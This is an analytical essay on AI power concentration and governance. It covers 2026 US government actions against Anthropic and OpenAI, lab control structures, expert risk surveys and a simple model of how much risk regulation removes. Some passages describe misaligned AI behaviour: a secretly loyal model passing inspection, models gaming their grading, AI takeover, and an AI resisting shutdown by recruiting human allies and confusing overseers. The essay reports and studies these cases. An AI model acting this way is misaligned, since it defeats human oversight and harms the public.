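Even if alignment is solved, developers could use AI to seize power, because an aligned system pursues the aims they intended. It may even be more useful to them than a misaligned system, which could act against them. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders from anyone, and this would be a real obstacle for an official or an ordinary employee. It protects much less against the people who control training, because they can retrain the model to comply.

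A secret loyalty would also be hard for inspectors to detect, for the same reason misalignment is. A model that serves one person might behave normally in every test that doesn't involve that person's interests. Forethought thinks a single project could install a secret loyalty more easily, since fewer independent experts would be in a position to find it.

### What the US government did in 2026

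Nobody has attempted a coup with AI, but the first clear evidence of how a government uses its power over a frontier lab came in 2026.

| Government action | Date | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon labels Claude a supply chain risk | 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A district judge struck it down on 27 August |
| The same determination | 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |
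| Commerce Department requires export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a regulation on foreign military intelligence | The department lifted the controls on 30 June |
| Administration asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Launch on 26 June | None, since the request was voluntary | The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July |

Anthropic's contracts allowed national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then determined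 that Claude was a supply chain risk and ordered it removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon used two statutes, so the challenges went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared sabotage by the company.

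In Washington, an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The statute covers a supplier that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilful operation or control, so the supplier's motive doesn't matter. Judge Henderson's dissent warned that any contractor willing to enforce restrictions on its product that the Pentagon found unreasonable would then count as a risk. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, has an interest in a narrow reading, but Henderson's worry seems right. A lab that refuses to help with surveillance is a check on the government, and under this ruling the government can exclude the lab for refusing.

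Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a private letter to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

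The department called this an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the letter is new in treating a model itself as controlled technology and remote use of a model as an export. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over it. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

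The two sides disagree about why it happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says this revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

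Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a different version in October. He claimed that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic's statement mentions no such refusal. Both accounts could be partly true, since the company spoke to officials before it published the statement and plainly thought the jailbreak unimportant. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the administration was already fighting the company in court.

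The letter's origin adds to the suspicion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, which also makes its own models, and calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing. At a congressional hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed it, because letters of this kind don't require their approval.

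On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

On the day of the exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, telling Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

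The executive order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but one letter to one company seems to have been enough to get another company to comply. This kind of pressure is much easier to apply when there are only a few companies.

Michael endorsed export controls as a way to keep uncooperative companies in line. As a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, he is also responsible for relations with the labs and for how they report incidents. This combination is unfortunate because a lab that has just had an accident would have to report it through a system run by an official who favours strong penalties for uncooperative labs.

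These events show that the US government can remove a frontier model from the market within hours. They don't show that it did so for a bad reason. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries that an administration could use the same power to secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, or to hold back one model while approving another from a company in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has reported either abuse, but an outsider would have trouble detecting one.

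### Who controls a lab

Labs, as well as governments, may hold power that needs checking. If rules leave only a few labs at the frontier, the public has a stronger interest in who controls each one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, gives an unusually clear view of who controls one lab.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a plan that leaves Anthropic's public shareholders almost no control. The plan creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company, so they win any such vote even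 if every other shareholder opposes them.

This kind of control doesn't depend on wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote. The arrangement ends once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, and that the trust would run the company only after enough of them had left. That would make the trust a weaker check on the founders than the directors' power to dismiss a chief executive suggests. Mowshowitz also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The employees may therefore matter more than the trustees in a serious dispute. Many of them joined because of the company's stated mission, but they also own shares, so their interests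 overlap with the founders'.

A reasonable argument for this structure is that it could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). For example, shareholders who could dismiss the founders might have objected when Anthropic postponed a training run. But the structure would also protect a bad decision by the founders, because nobody outside the company could vote to reverse it.

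None of these arrangements protects the company from the government. The founders' 50.1% did not let them refuse the letter of 12 June, and a public shareholder with 90% of the votes would have had to comply too. A government could also restrain founders who misused a powerful model, provided it learned of the misuse and wasn't taking part in it.

### Would power concentrate anyway?

AI became concentrated without regulation causing it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expected cost to be the cause. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 operations. The data centre for that run would hold tens of millions of chips as fast as an H100 and draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The total investment would be hundreds of billions of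 dollars, more than almost any company in the world could afford. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the money, at least, is on the scale Belfield projected.

If only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, leaving them unregulated will keep power with their founders and boards rather than spread it more widely. Regulation can add checks that a market doesn't provide, such as a law requiring labs to tell the public about models they use only internally.

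The events of 2026 support this argument in one respect. The United States had no statute for blocking dangerous models, but the government blocked two models using a law written for other purposes. The labs were therefore still subject to government control, but without the deadlines, published criteria and right of appeal that a good statute would have included.

The James Madison Institute, an advocacy think tank that opposes new powers, warns that a regulatory chokepoint becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that labs voluntarily share models with the government's testing centre a few weeks before release. But the June order also relied on voluntary sharing, and the government still threatened companies that stayed out.

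A new law would help only if it also limited the existing legal tools. If Congress created a careful procedure for blocking models but left export letters available, an official who found the procedure inconvenient could send another letter instead. To address this problem, the Center for American Progress asks for disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses.

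### Who could override each safeguard?

A law can limit officials to a few defined dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the people who interpret the definitions can widen them. This happened with "manipulate" in the supply chain statute and with "export" in June. An expiry date is harder to reinterpret. If every order to withhold a model lapsed after 30 days unless a court extended it, an official would have to defend a broad reading in court quickly and repeatedly.

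A court can overrule the executive, but it may take too long. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued over the export controls by the end of June, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, before the case could make much difference. In the supply chain dispute, a judge provisionally blocked one of the two designations on 26 March, about three weeks after the Pentagon made it, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. Her final ruling took another five months, and a month later the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon on national security.

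American law has a stronger model in its rules on censorship. A government that wants to license films must decide promptly, go to court itself and prove its case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it's unclear whether weights count as speech. This would put the burden of delay on the government. Judges would still have to assess secret technical evidence, and they may defer to the officials who present it.

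**Public reports.** The office that writes a report can usually classify it. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.) A law could require the government to announce within days that it had restricted a model and to give the order's legal basis and expiry date, none of which would help an attacker.

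A lab can withhold logs from inspectors, and the government can dismiss inspectors who embarrass it. The American testing centre for AI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also sent the June letter, so the centre's staff would be in a difficult position if they thought the letter unjustified. Inspectors would be harder to silence if they had fixed terms and reported to Congress and the courts as well as the executive.

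Congress could reserve the right to cancel a restriction, as the Center for American Progress suggests. Under the US Constitution, however, it generally has to pass a new law to do this, and if the president vetoes that law, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. This power might stop an abuse that offended both parties, but probably not one that benefited the majority party.

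**Several keyholders.** A drastic power, such as shutting down a data centre remotely, could require approval from several people. Say each keyholder has a 20% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a justified one:

| Rule | Abusive order goes through | Justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
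| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree prevents more abuse and blocks less justified action than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring all three to agree protects much better against abuse but often blocks justified action. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the same president appoints all three and they always agree, the figures are 20% and 10% under every rule. A court, a legislature and an allied government would be more independent of one another than three departments.

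Keeping AI projects separate is attractive mainly because rival labs can check one another without an official's permission. But they protect the public only if they don't all give in to pressure. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Having several suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to do without the one that had refused. A single lab might have been harder to replace, though a government might also have been more tempted to take it over. Having several projects is a better defence against a lab that misuses its own model than against a government, because rivals gain by exposing the lab, while a government can choose among them.

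### Belfield's allied project

Belfield accepts more concentration than any of these safeguards would allow, and tries to constrain it by involving several countries. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together at a few facilities with extensive security. They would agree on a pilot, run it, and gradually increase investment if it went well. The remaining projects would then join, and the partners would seek agreements with their adversaries.

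Two other institutions would support the project. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check each country's regulation of frontier AI. A treaty would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

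Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a giant project run by one company or one state. It has an advantage over a purely American project because an abusive order would need the cooperation of more than one government. A serious weakness is that once the remaining projects had joined, no Western rival would be left to expose wrongdoing, which is the situation Forethought fears. Whoever controlled the chip treaty could also punish a country for political reasons by withdrawing its certificate.

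The economic argument for the plan is less certain than it was in 2024. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs and acknowledged that large algorithmic gains would weaken the case. Kaplan disclosed in December that several Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that a company can still reach the frontier without such runs.

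Who gains power depends most on whether the allies could actually block a decision. If the data centres were in the United States and run by American staff, a president could ignore the allies' votes and keep using the models. The Netherlands could respond by stopping exports of ASML's machines, but this would only limit the supply of future chips, and existing ones would keep running. The allies would therefore need some physical control, such as facilities on their own territory or keys without which the largest runs can't start. They would have to obtain it during the pilot, while rival projects still exist and they can refuse to join.

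## How much of total AI risk does this leverage touch?

Governing a few labs and chip suppliers lowers some AI risks and raises the risk of power concentration, so its overall value depends on how big each risk is. Nobody has measured this, though surveys give a rough idea. A simple calculation with invented inputs suggests that such governance would affect almost all AI risk but remove only about a sixth of it. With other reasonable inputs, the share removed is 4% or 39%, depending mostly on whether extra time helps researchers align AI systems.

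### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then change their answers.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once on the assumption that nobody takes new measures, and once on the assumption that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They gave these average chances of catastrophe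 by 2030:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Part of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

(The last column is the fall divided by the starting figure, to the nearest 5%.)

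"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or a malfunction. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures, and all 24 more than a 5% chance with pragmatic measures.

The study also ranked the risks by average severity. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49 out of 5, power centralisation 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order at the top means very little. The 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics.

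Comparing the risks is harder still because different experts rated each one, in groups of 34 to 163. Specialists in a risk are probably more worried about it than experts in other fields. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no past record to go by. All the answers predate Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in.

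The last column isn't a reliable estimate of what governance can achieve, because the experts were given only a one-sentence description of the pragmatic measures. One expert may have imagined tests inside labs and another retraining for people who lose their jobs. The experts also weren't asked which measures would work. When they were asked who is responsible for dealing with each risk, they named general-purpose AI developers and governments far more often than infrastructure providers, a group that includes the suppliers of computing power. Their answers fit the idea that a few developers matter a great deal, but give less support to relying on chip suppliers.

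### Surveys that start from a catastrophe

Another way to divide up the risk is to ask people to assume that an AI catastrophe has happened and say what caused it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) did this with AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. It offered five scenarios: one hostile superintelligent system, many systems that had learned to seek influence, systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

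The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one researcher put the probability at 70% or more. Most respondents had become less worried about the scenario of a single hostile system since they entered the field.

The survey dates from August 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so it is mostly of historical interest. It had no separate category for a small group using AI to take power, and Clarke and colleagues concede that the scenarios may overlap. Still, it used the right kind of question for working out shares of total risk.

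A newer survey of this kind, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), questioned 241 language models instead of people. Kauk asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and what the main cause would be. Their median estimate was 10%. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers about the cause, an AI race for 10%, organisational failure for 1% and malicious use for almost none.

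The 241 models' answers are not independent, because the models learned from much the same text. Of their explanations, 18% referred to experts, surveys or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers likely reflect training data, including published polls of people. Human AI researchers had given answers ranging from 0% to 100% to the same question.

The causes people expect also depend on the size of the disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Including disasters of this size in total AI risk therefore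 gives accidents and misuse a large share, and gives misalignment a much smaller share than counting only permanent catastrophes would.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, alignment researcher Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

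A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a risk close to 50% over three years if the labs take no proactive steps. The two numbers are compatible. A 10% risk every year comes to 27% over three years, and reaching 50% takes about 20% a year, which may be what he meant by "significantly higher".

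Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. He knows the labs better than almost anyone who answers surveys, but his estimate is far above most others. In the survey of human researchers that Kauk used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, with no time limit. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress is rapid. (The questions differ, since a takeover might kill fewer people than that.) Neither group had seen the autumn's results in mathematics, which are part of the reason Christiano became more worried, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin,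 2026).

Misalignment's share of total AI risk depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose all other AI risks of similar severity add up to 5% over three years (an invented figure). Misalignment then makes up 84% of the total if the risk of takeover is 27%, and 38% if it is 3%. We can't tell from one person's warning which figure is closer to the truth, but the warning is a good reason to include a case in which misalignment dominates.

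### Why a ranking does not give shares

Rankings of concern mostly reflect what respondents spend their time thinking about. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey about threats to the United States, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three concerns. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use. A researcher who thinks an AI takeover is quite likely could still name malicious use, for instance because fraud is already hurting people.

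The Delphi study contains an example of the same gap. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity.

Votes for a single cause can similarly misstate its share of the risk. If every language model in Kauk's survey assigned 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the other three causes, loss of control would get 100% of the votes.

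The probabilities can't be treated as shares of total risk either if the risks can overlap. Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each add up to at least 180%. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they always happened together, it would be no higher than the highest individual probability. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability and warn readers not to infer it.

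A threshold also gives very different disasters the same weight. A 21% chance of an attack that kills a million people means 210,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a takeover that kills 800 million means 8 million. The attack is much the larger risk when measured by probability, even though the takeover accounts for about 38 times as many expected deaths.

Competition between developers shouldn't have its own share of total risk, because it only amplifies other risks. Suppose misaligned systems cause 40 of 100 possible catastrophes, and 20 of those 40 happen only because a developer skipped tests to beat a rival. A survey with a separate category for racing may count those 20 twice and arrive at 120 catastrophes. Without that category, a rule that prevents the 20 by slowing the race counts as removing half of the misalignment risk.

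### Shares times fractions

A simple model can show which of these uncertainties matter. For each kind of risk k, let s_k be its share of total AI risk and f_k the fraction of it that governing a few labs and chip suppliers removes. The net reduction is

s_1f_1 + s_2f_2 + s_3f_3 + s_4f_4,

and a fraction is negative where control adds risk. All the inputs here are illustrative. The fraction for misuse is the highest, at 0.4, because denying access works for a while. Misalignment and accidents get 0.2 each, since rules can enforce only the precautions somebody knows about and delay may help a little. Power concentration gets −0.2 because officials and favoured companies can abuse the same controls.

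The table applies these fractions to two sets of risk shares. In the balanced case, no kind of risk makes up more than 40% of the total. The misalignment-heavy case represents the view of someone who largely accepts Christiano's warning.

| Kind of risk | Fraction removed | Balanced: share | Balanced: reduction | Misalignment-heavy: share | Misalignment-heavy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
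| Misuse | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Misalignment | 0.2 | 40% | 8% | 70% | 14% |
| Accidents | 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Power concentration | −0.2 | 25% | −5% | 10% | −2% |
| Total | | 100% | 15% | 100% | 18% |

The totals are surprisingly close given how different the shares are. Even converting the Delphi figures into shares (38% for weapons and cyberattacks, 30% for misalignment and 32% for power centralisation) gives a total of 15%, although those figures weren't meant to be used this way and leave out accidents.

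Changing the fraction for misalignment has a much larger effect:

| Misalignment risk removed | Net reduction, balanced | Net reduction, misalignment-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| A fifth | 15% | 18% |
| Half | 27% | 39% |

Two people can agree that misalignment is 70% of the danger and still disagree almost tenfold about what governance is worth, because only one of them expects researchers to use the extra time to make real progress on alignment before a less careful developer catches up.

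Greater concern about misalignment strengthens the case for controlling a few companies only if that control removes more than a tenth of misalignment risk. If f is the fraction removed, the net reduction in risk is 0.07 + 0.4f in the balanced case and 0.04 + 0.7f in the misalignment-heavy case. These are equal at f = 0.1, and below that the reduction is smaller in the misalignment-heavy case.

Christiano holds one view that raises this fraction and another that lowers it. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so a delay has plenty of room to improve those odds. But he thinks the labs' security is too weak for them to slow down safely, because a rival could steal the models or the methods and carry on. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both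 OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view.

If he is right about security, the order of the rules matters a lot. A pause that may remove little misalignment risk before the labs are secure could remove far more a year later, once they are. A government can require better security from half a dozen companies without knowing anything about alignment.

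### When protection against misuse fades

The fraction of 0.4 for misuse hides an assumption about time. Suppose restrictions block a share e of the misuse of some new capability for L months, until equally good models are freely available. The capability stays dangerous for T months, until defenders have repaired whatever it exploits. If misuse would otherwise be spread evenly over that period, restrictions remove

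f = eL/T.

With e = 0.8 and L = 6, near the upper end of the measured lags, f is 0.4 only if defenders need just a year. If they need longer, the benefit shrinks:

| Capability stays dangerous for | Misuse removed | Net reduction, balanced | Net reduction, misalignment-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 15% | 18% |
| 2 years | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 5 years | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| Indefinitely | close to 0% | 5% | 14% |

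A flaw in a web browser belongs near the top of this table, and a method for making a pathogen that nobody can treat belongs near the bottom. Restricting the pathogen method would still be worthwhile if defenders used the six months to prepare. The assumption that misuse is spread evenly probably overstates the benefit of restriction, because criminals take time to adopt new tools and much of the misuse would come after the restriction had stopped working.

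Misuse matters more in the balanced case, so its total falls by two thirds, while the misalignment-heavy total falls by less than a quarter. If restrictions stop no misuse in the long run and delay does nothing for alignment, the balanced total would be −3%. Governance would then slightly increase overall risk, because the only large effect left is the added risk of power concentration. The misalignment-heavy total would be zero.

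### Risks that turn into one another

The model adds up different kinds of risk as if they were independent, but they interact. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma: AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over if it is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it gives its controllers more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. Governance that reduces misalignment risk may therefore increase the risk of power concentration, which would offset some of the reduction.

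If a fifth of the misalignment risk that delay removes returns in another form, 7 of the 35 points come back, and the 39% in the misalignment-heavy case falls to 32%. A much larger share would have to return to cancel the benefit of solving alignment, but this is some reason to prepare, before an aligned system exists, checks on the people who would control it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against combining different routes to catastrophe in one universal equation, partly because blocking one route can leave others open. It gives no probabilities. This objection is a good reason not to treat 15% or 18% as a forecast. It is a weaker reason not to use the model to find which assumptions need arguing for, since anyone who says that governing a few companies would "greatly reduce AI risk" is already making unstated assumptions about every term in the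 sum.

### Risk touched and risk removed

A policy touches a risk if it changes the probability of harm at all. The risk it removes is only the chance that the harm would happen without the policy but not with it.

With the original fractions, control over labs and chips affects all four kinds of risk. It raises the risk from power concentration and lowers the other three, which make up 75% of the total in the balanced case and 90% in the misalignment-heavy case. Total risk falls by only 15% and 18%, respectively. In the misalignment-heavy case, a supporter who says the policy helps with 90% of AI risk and a critic who says more than 80% of the risk remains would both be right.

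A measure can touch much more risk than it removes. For example, a compulsory test before launch touches the misalignment risk of every released model, but removes very little of it if misaligned models usually pass.

Governance also adds risk by concentrating power. In the balanced case, it removes 20 points of risk and adds 5, for a net reduction of 15%. Courts, expiry dates and public reports could reduce the added risk without weakening the reductions elsewhere. Eliminating it would raise the net reduction to 20%, as much as raising the fraction for misuse from 0.4 to 0.6. A legislature may find it easier to write a fair procedure than to keep a capability secret for 50% longer.

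### Is AI risk unusually tractable?

Having few developers to govern makes AI risk more tractable, meaning that a given amount of effort achieves more, but only for the part of the risk that would disappear if those developers complied. Five developers are easier to persuade and cheaper to inspect than five hundred, and people who want more work on AI risk often cite the small number of actors as a reason the problem is unusually tractable. In the balanced case, however, perfect compliance with the rules still leaves 85% of the risk.

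A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which helped governments agree to phase out those gases. It also helped that chemists could find substitutes. AI development is similarly concentrated in a few companies, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to align a very capable system, which would be the equivalent of those substitutes.

The advantage also lasts only while the chokepoint does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it holds for as long as it is needed. If it fails, restrictions no longer prevent misuse or buy useful time, but inspectors still prevent some accidents at the big labs and officials still have their new powers. The expected reduction in the balanced case is then

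0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × (−3%) = 7.8%.

In the misalignment-heavy case, the figure is about 11%. Both figures would be roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large if the chokepoint were certain to hold.

Removing a small share of the total risk can still be worthwhile. If the total risk of an AI catastrophe were 10%, removing 7.8% of it would lower it to about 9.2%, a reduction of nearly one percentage point. Few governments can reduce the chance of catastrophe that much by regulating a dozen companies. The small number of actors is therefore a good reason to do this work, but it gives little reason to expect the work to solve most of the problem, or to spend less on alignment research and on defences that don't depend on a chokepoint.

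### What an enforceable halt would change

Supporters of a halt can reply that these fractions are low only because the policies are weak. If governments used their control over chips and labs to stop frontier development, they would affect nearly every kind of risk. Criminals would get no new capabilities, nobody would train a more powerful misaligned system, labs would run fewer dangerous experiments, and no company or state could pull further ahead with a stronger model.

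Suppose a halt holds and removes 80% of misalignment risk and 60% of both misuse risk and accident risk, but doubles the added risk of power concentration because whoever enforces it needs sweeping powers. Total risk then falls by a net 43% in the balanced case and 64% in the misalignment-heavy case, about three times the reduction from the milder rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some support. If AI becomes as good as the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure is 2%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. However, these forecasts compare two hypothetical scenarios and don't estimate what would happen if a government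 tried to force the world from one to the other.

The case for a halt then depends on how likely it is to be enforced. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, a halt beats the milder rules only if its chance of success is above 35% in the balanced case (15 divided by 43) or 28% in the misalignment-heavy case. Governments don't have to choose only one, because a halt would need chip registries, inspectors and secure labs, which they can fund under milder rules first. The halt also has to last until researchers know how to proceed safely. If it ends after five years and they have made no progress, most of the risk has only been delayed by five years.

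Supporters of a halt have plenty of evidence that the danger warrants a drastic response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. These estimates increase the value of an effective halt but don't make it easier to enforce.

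The small number of companies helps most with starting a pause. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. The staff of those two companies could therefore start a pause, but they couldn't keep it going for years with rivals only months behind.

Waiting also makes a halt harder because more capable AI systems may be better able to resist it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that a capable AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. The US government got two models withdrawn within hours in June 2026,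 but the company complied and the models did not resist.
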